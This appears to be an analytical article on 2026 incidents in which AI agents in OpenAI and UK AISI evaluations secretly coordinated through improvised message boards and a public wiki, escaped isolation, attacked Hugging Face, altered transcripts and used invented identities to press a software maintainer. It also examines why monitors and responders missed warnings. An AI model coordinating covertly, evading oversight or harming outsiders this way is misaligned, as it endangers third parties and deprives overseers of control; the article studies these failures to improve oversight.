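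Working out what had happened took Wijk and colleagues six days at OpenAI, over three visits, and about $400,000 worth of model time. For the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. They received a much broader set, selected by whether an agent had used the board, only on the third visit. Most transcripts were missing small parts, and agents had altered about 7 per cent of them in places. The AI agents that helped with the analysis wrote well over a thousand pages and often took the side of the agents they were reading about. One summarised a deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive.

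Responders knew on 27 June that agents meant to be isolated were exchanging messages. That would have been enough to justify a pause, even though a person on call can't work out the whole incident in half an hour.

The investigation can't show how well OpenAI handled its warnings. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later, and the company's response was not covered. The evidence for the May sighting and the 27 June decision therefore comes from OpenAI's own account. That account is credible on these points because they embarrass the company, but it may leave out other warnings.

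### Alerts that nobody connected

The task in ExploitGym is to break into software, so the responders of 27 June probably expected some probing of the network. Most security alerts are harmless, and once the responders had found an ordinary source for this one, they seemed to have reason to treat it as explained. The explanation also included a more worrying fact, the message board, but the staff had no clear rule for treating communication between agents as an incident in itself. OpenAI now acknowledges that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety and security incidents.

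The leaders of the July response also did not know about the board, although at least two groups at their company already did. One team had seen it in use in late May, and the on-call staff had learned of it a month later. The responders had preserved the old store's data when they took it offline, so the messages were probably still available.

Without that knowledge, the leaders dealt with the intrusion in the usual way, by closing the route the intruder had used and restoring the service. This makes sense against an outsider, who then has to find another way in. But OpenAI itself had launched these intruders, and it launched new ones as soon as the evaluations resumed.

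Stopping the run on 27 June might have done little by itself to prevent the break-in. Agents had a new message board less than three days after the rebuilt store came online, so OpenAI would also have had to isolate them properly or withdraw the model.

A response in late May could have done more, because the model mainly responsible for the attack was still in training in May and June. OpenAI found that training had rewarded agents for using improvised channels, and that the agents that set up the new board in July came from a model trained while the first board existed. The delay therefore gave the model time to learn the behaviour and individual agents time to act. OpenAI writes in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in a blog post of the same day that they "should have".

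### A second message board, on a public wiki

On 4 September 2026, four researchers reported that agents had also been communicating on a public website. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts, most of them on DSE wiki, a German-language site for programmers that people had edited only about 20 times in ten years. The agents were doing timed research tasks that required looking up facts online, and they were supposed to be able to read websites but not write to them. They used the wiki to share answers and ways around their restrictions.

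The agents first managed to write to the wiki on 24 May. According to Simon Willison's timeline, a human moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and removed them as spam. The activity surged on 16 June, and agents made about 13,000 edits over the following week. Some agents noticed the deletions and made backup copies. The edits stopped abruptly on 22 June, apart from a last burst on 1 and 2 July.

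The researchers told Reuters that they found the posts in late August while searching online for unauthorised agent activity. Public discovery came 103 days after the first successful edit, although almost all the evidence had been on an open website throughout. The moderator had seen it after nine days but had no reason to suspect anything worse than spam.

The dates of the edits come from the wiki's records. Much of the rest is inference, and the researchers call their overall account a best guess. They had no access to the agents' chains of thought and could not tell whether the tasks were part of training or testing. They believe these agents were a separate group from those that attacked Hugging Face.

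They also believe that OpenAI discovered the board in June. Internet addresses that they link to OpenAI first visited the wiki on 21 June, a day before the edits stopped, which suggests that OpenAI intervened. The timing is good circumstantial evidence, but the edits could also have stopped because a batch of tasks ended, and further edits in July show that any intervention did not close the route completely.

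The researchers counted visits to the wiki from 33 OpenAI-related addresses on 26 June. The next day, on-call staff in the Hugging Face case learned of the other message board and let the evaluation continue. If the researchers are right, several people at OpenAI may have been studying one improvised board while their colleagues judged another to be no reason to stop. There is no evidence that the two groups were in contact.

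### How OpenAI replied

Raphael Satter reported on 5 September that OpenAI had confirmed that its agents used wiki sites as message boards. A spokesperson told Reuters that the activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face incident and so would not have belonged in a report on it. This is a fair reason to leave the activity out of that report, but it does not explain why OpenAI published nothing about it elsewhere.

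Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI's statement did not say what the company had known or when. *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* repeats Reuters' earlier finding that officials had learned of the incident weeks before and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Fortune also reports an allegation that executives pressed employees to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but the allegation was about executives.

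Reuters later reported that researchers had found at least ten sites besides the wiki, and that OpenAI did not directly answer questions about the total. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who were still finding new ones on 10 September. So outsiders, who could see only the agents' public posts, were doing part of the detection after the fact.

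Keeping an early warning private makes other overseers' work harder. If OpenAI did know about the wiki by 21 June, it had 20 days before the attack on Hugging Face to warn website owners that its agents might be using their sites without permission. A general warning would probably not have stopped the break-in, but it could have helped Hugging Face's investigators identify the intruder sooner.

OpenAI argued that the industry has no clear standard for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what people intended. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, the European code of practice that OpenAI has signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but a wiki full of agents' notes fits neither category well. A rule that applies only after serious harm comes too late for early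 warning, and it would not have required OpenAI to report the first note of 12 May or the message board of late June.

### Coordination in a British government test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident of its own in July and disclosed it in August. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

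One agent left public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also explained how to reuse the accounts and materials it had left, and later agents found and used them. As at OpenAI, agents in supposedly independent tests found each other through a shared outside service.

The behaviour began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. Within minutes, the evaluation team began reading the agent's activity, and they soon found that the agent had proposed malicious code to a real software project. AISI ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

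| Case | First known sign | First noticed by a person | Recognition | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Note of 12 May | Late May | 20 July | OpenAI begins stopping runs on 19 July |
| Wiki | Edit of 24 May | 2 June, as spam | Perhaps 21 June inside OpenAI; 4 September in public | Perhaps 22 June |
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | 28 July | Within about an hour of the alert |

AISI's alert was no better than OpenAI's. It came from general monitoring, concerned network traffic and contained no information about coordination. But AISI's staff responded differently. They opened the agent's record at once and stopped every related run before they understood the full extent of the problem. Their decision was also easier, because they had found an attack on an outsider, while OpenAI's responders in June had found agents misusing an internal service.

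In the most serious case, the agent invented several identities to press a maintainer of the project to accept its code. Harm was prevented because the maintainer refused, not because the response was fast. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but concedes that harm was sometimes avoided only narrowly and through human vigilance.

### Whether detection was the problem

The simplest explanation of the Hugging Face break-in, that OpenAI's monitors failed, is largely true of July. Agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages on the new board, but no alert exposed it, and OpenAI was not running its chain-of-thought monitors on these evaluations.

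But in May and June, people did see the signs. A team saw the board in use about 46 days before the break-in, and the on-call staff identified it 14 days before. Either would have left plenty of time for a response as fast as AISI's. The evidence suggests that, in those weeks, people failed to recognize the signs and respond to them.

This failure looks simpler in hindsight than it was. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar alerts its staff dismissed that month, or how many of those dismissals were correct. But on 27 June the responders had more than an uncertain score to go on. They had confirmed that the board existed, and they misjudged how much it mattered.

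A better monitor might still have helped the people who received the alerts. An agent's written admission that it may be attacking a third party without permission is harder to dismiss than a report of unusual network traffic. The failures of monitoring and response are therefore connected, since a vague alert requires more judgement from the person who receives it. Sending more vague alerts to the same people under the same rules would probably have changed little.

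OpenAI describes the break-in as an outlier. It had switched off safeguards for the evaluation, many of the tasks were impossible, and the agents had far more room to reason than its customers' agents get. In later tests, OpenAI found that the instructions and software of its commercial product could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. The case is therefore poor evidence of how often customers' agents would attack anyone.

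They are weaker reasons to dismiss the coordination. The first message board began during ordinary training, when an agent lacked a file. The agents on the wiki were looking up facts, and those in AISI's tests mostly ran on another company's model. Every developer has to train and test a model before releasing it, and safeguards that apply only to commercial products don't cover that period, when all three incidents occurred. Switching off an agent's safeguards also doesn't explain why a person who had seen the message board failed to tell the people in charge.

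The cases are also unrepresentative because, in each one, a single organisation ran all the agents involved and had records of what they did. An overseer of agents run by several companies would have much less information and would probably be slower. On the other hand, incidents that somebody stopped early seldom become public, so published cases make overseers look slower than they usually are.

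### What changed afterwards

OpenAI's new rules address several of the points where the warnings were lost. OpenAI is listing the behaviours that staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents. It is also specifying which teams must join a response, who may stop a run and who may approve its restart. Under such rules, the on-call staff would have had to report the message board of 27 June to somebody with the authority to pause the evaluation, whatever they thought of it.

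The 30-minute rule requires staff to pause an activity unless they can show that a severe alert is false. This reverses the burden of proof from June, when the evaluation continued because nobody had shown that it was dangerous. However, the rule applies to the most severe alerts from chain-of-thought monitors, so a network alert like the one of 27 June might not qualify. Deciding how severe an alert is also relies on the same judgement that failed then. The rule will interrupt some harmless research, and if this happens often, staff will be under pressure to classify fewer alerts as severe.

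In August, OpenAI was still developing a tool to halt evaluations across the company by type of task or agent, and a mechanism to end a run automatically if the person on call did not answer. It had removed the package store from the research environment and was isolating the sandboxes more strictly. It was also changing its training to reward agents for stopping or asking for help when a task is broken, which could remove much of the incentive to cheat together.

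AISI is introducing monitoring that can block actions while an evaluation is running. It now requires staff to justify internet access instead of granting it by default, and is auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed.

OpenAI's plans rely heavily on reading chains of thought, and its newest model makes that harder. In a letter of 9 September, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) raised both the message boards and OpenAI's admission that GPT-6 Astra is "less monitorable" than its predecessor. If later agents write down less of what they do, responders will again have to work from indirect signs such as network traffic and failing servers. OpenAI is adding automated tests of whether its technical controls work. It could also test its staff by staging a message board without notice and timing how long they take to recognise it and stop the run.
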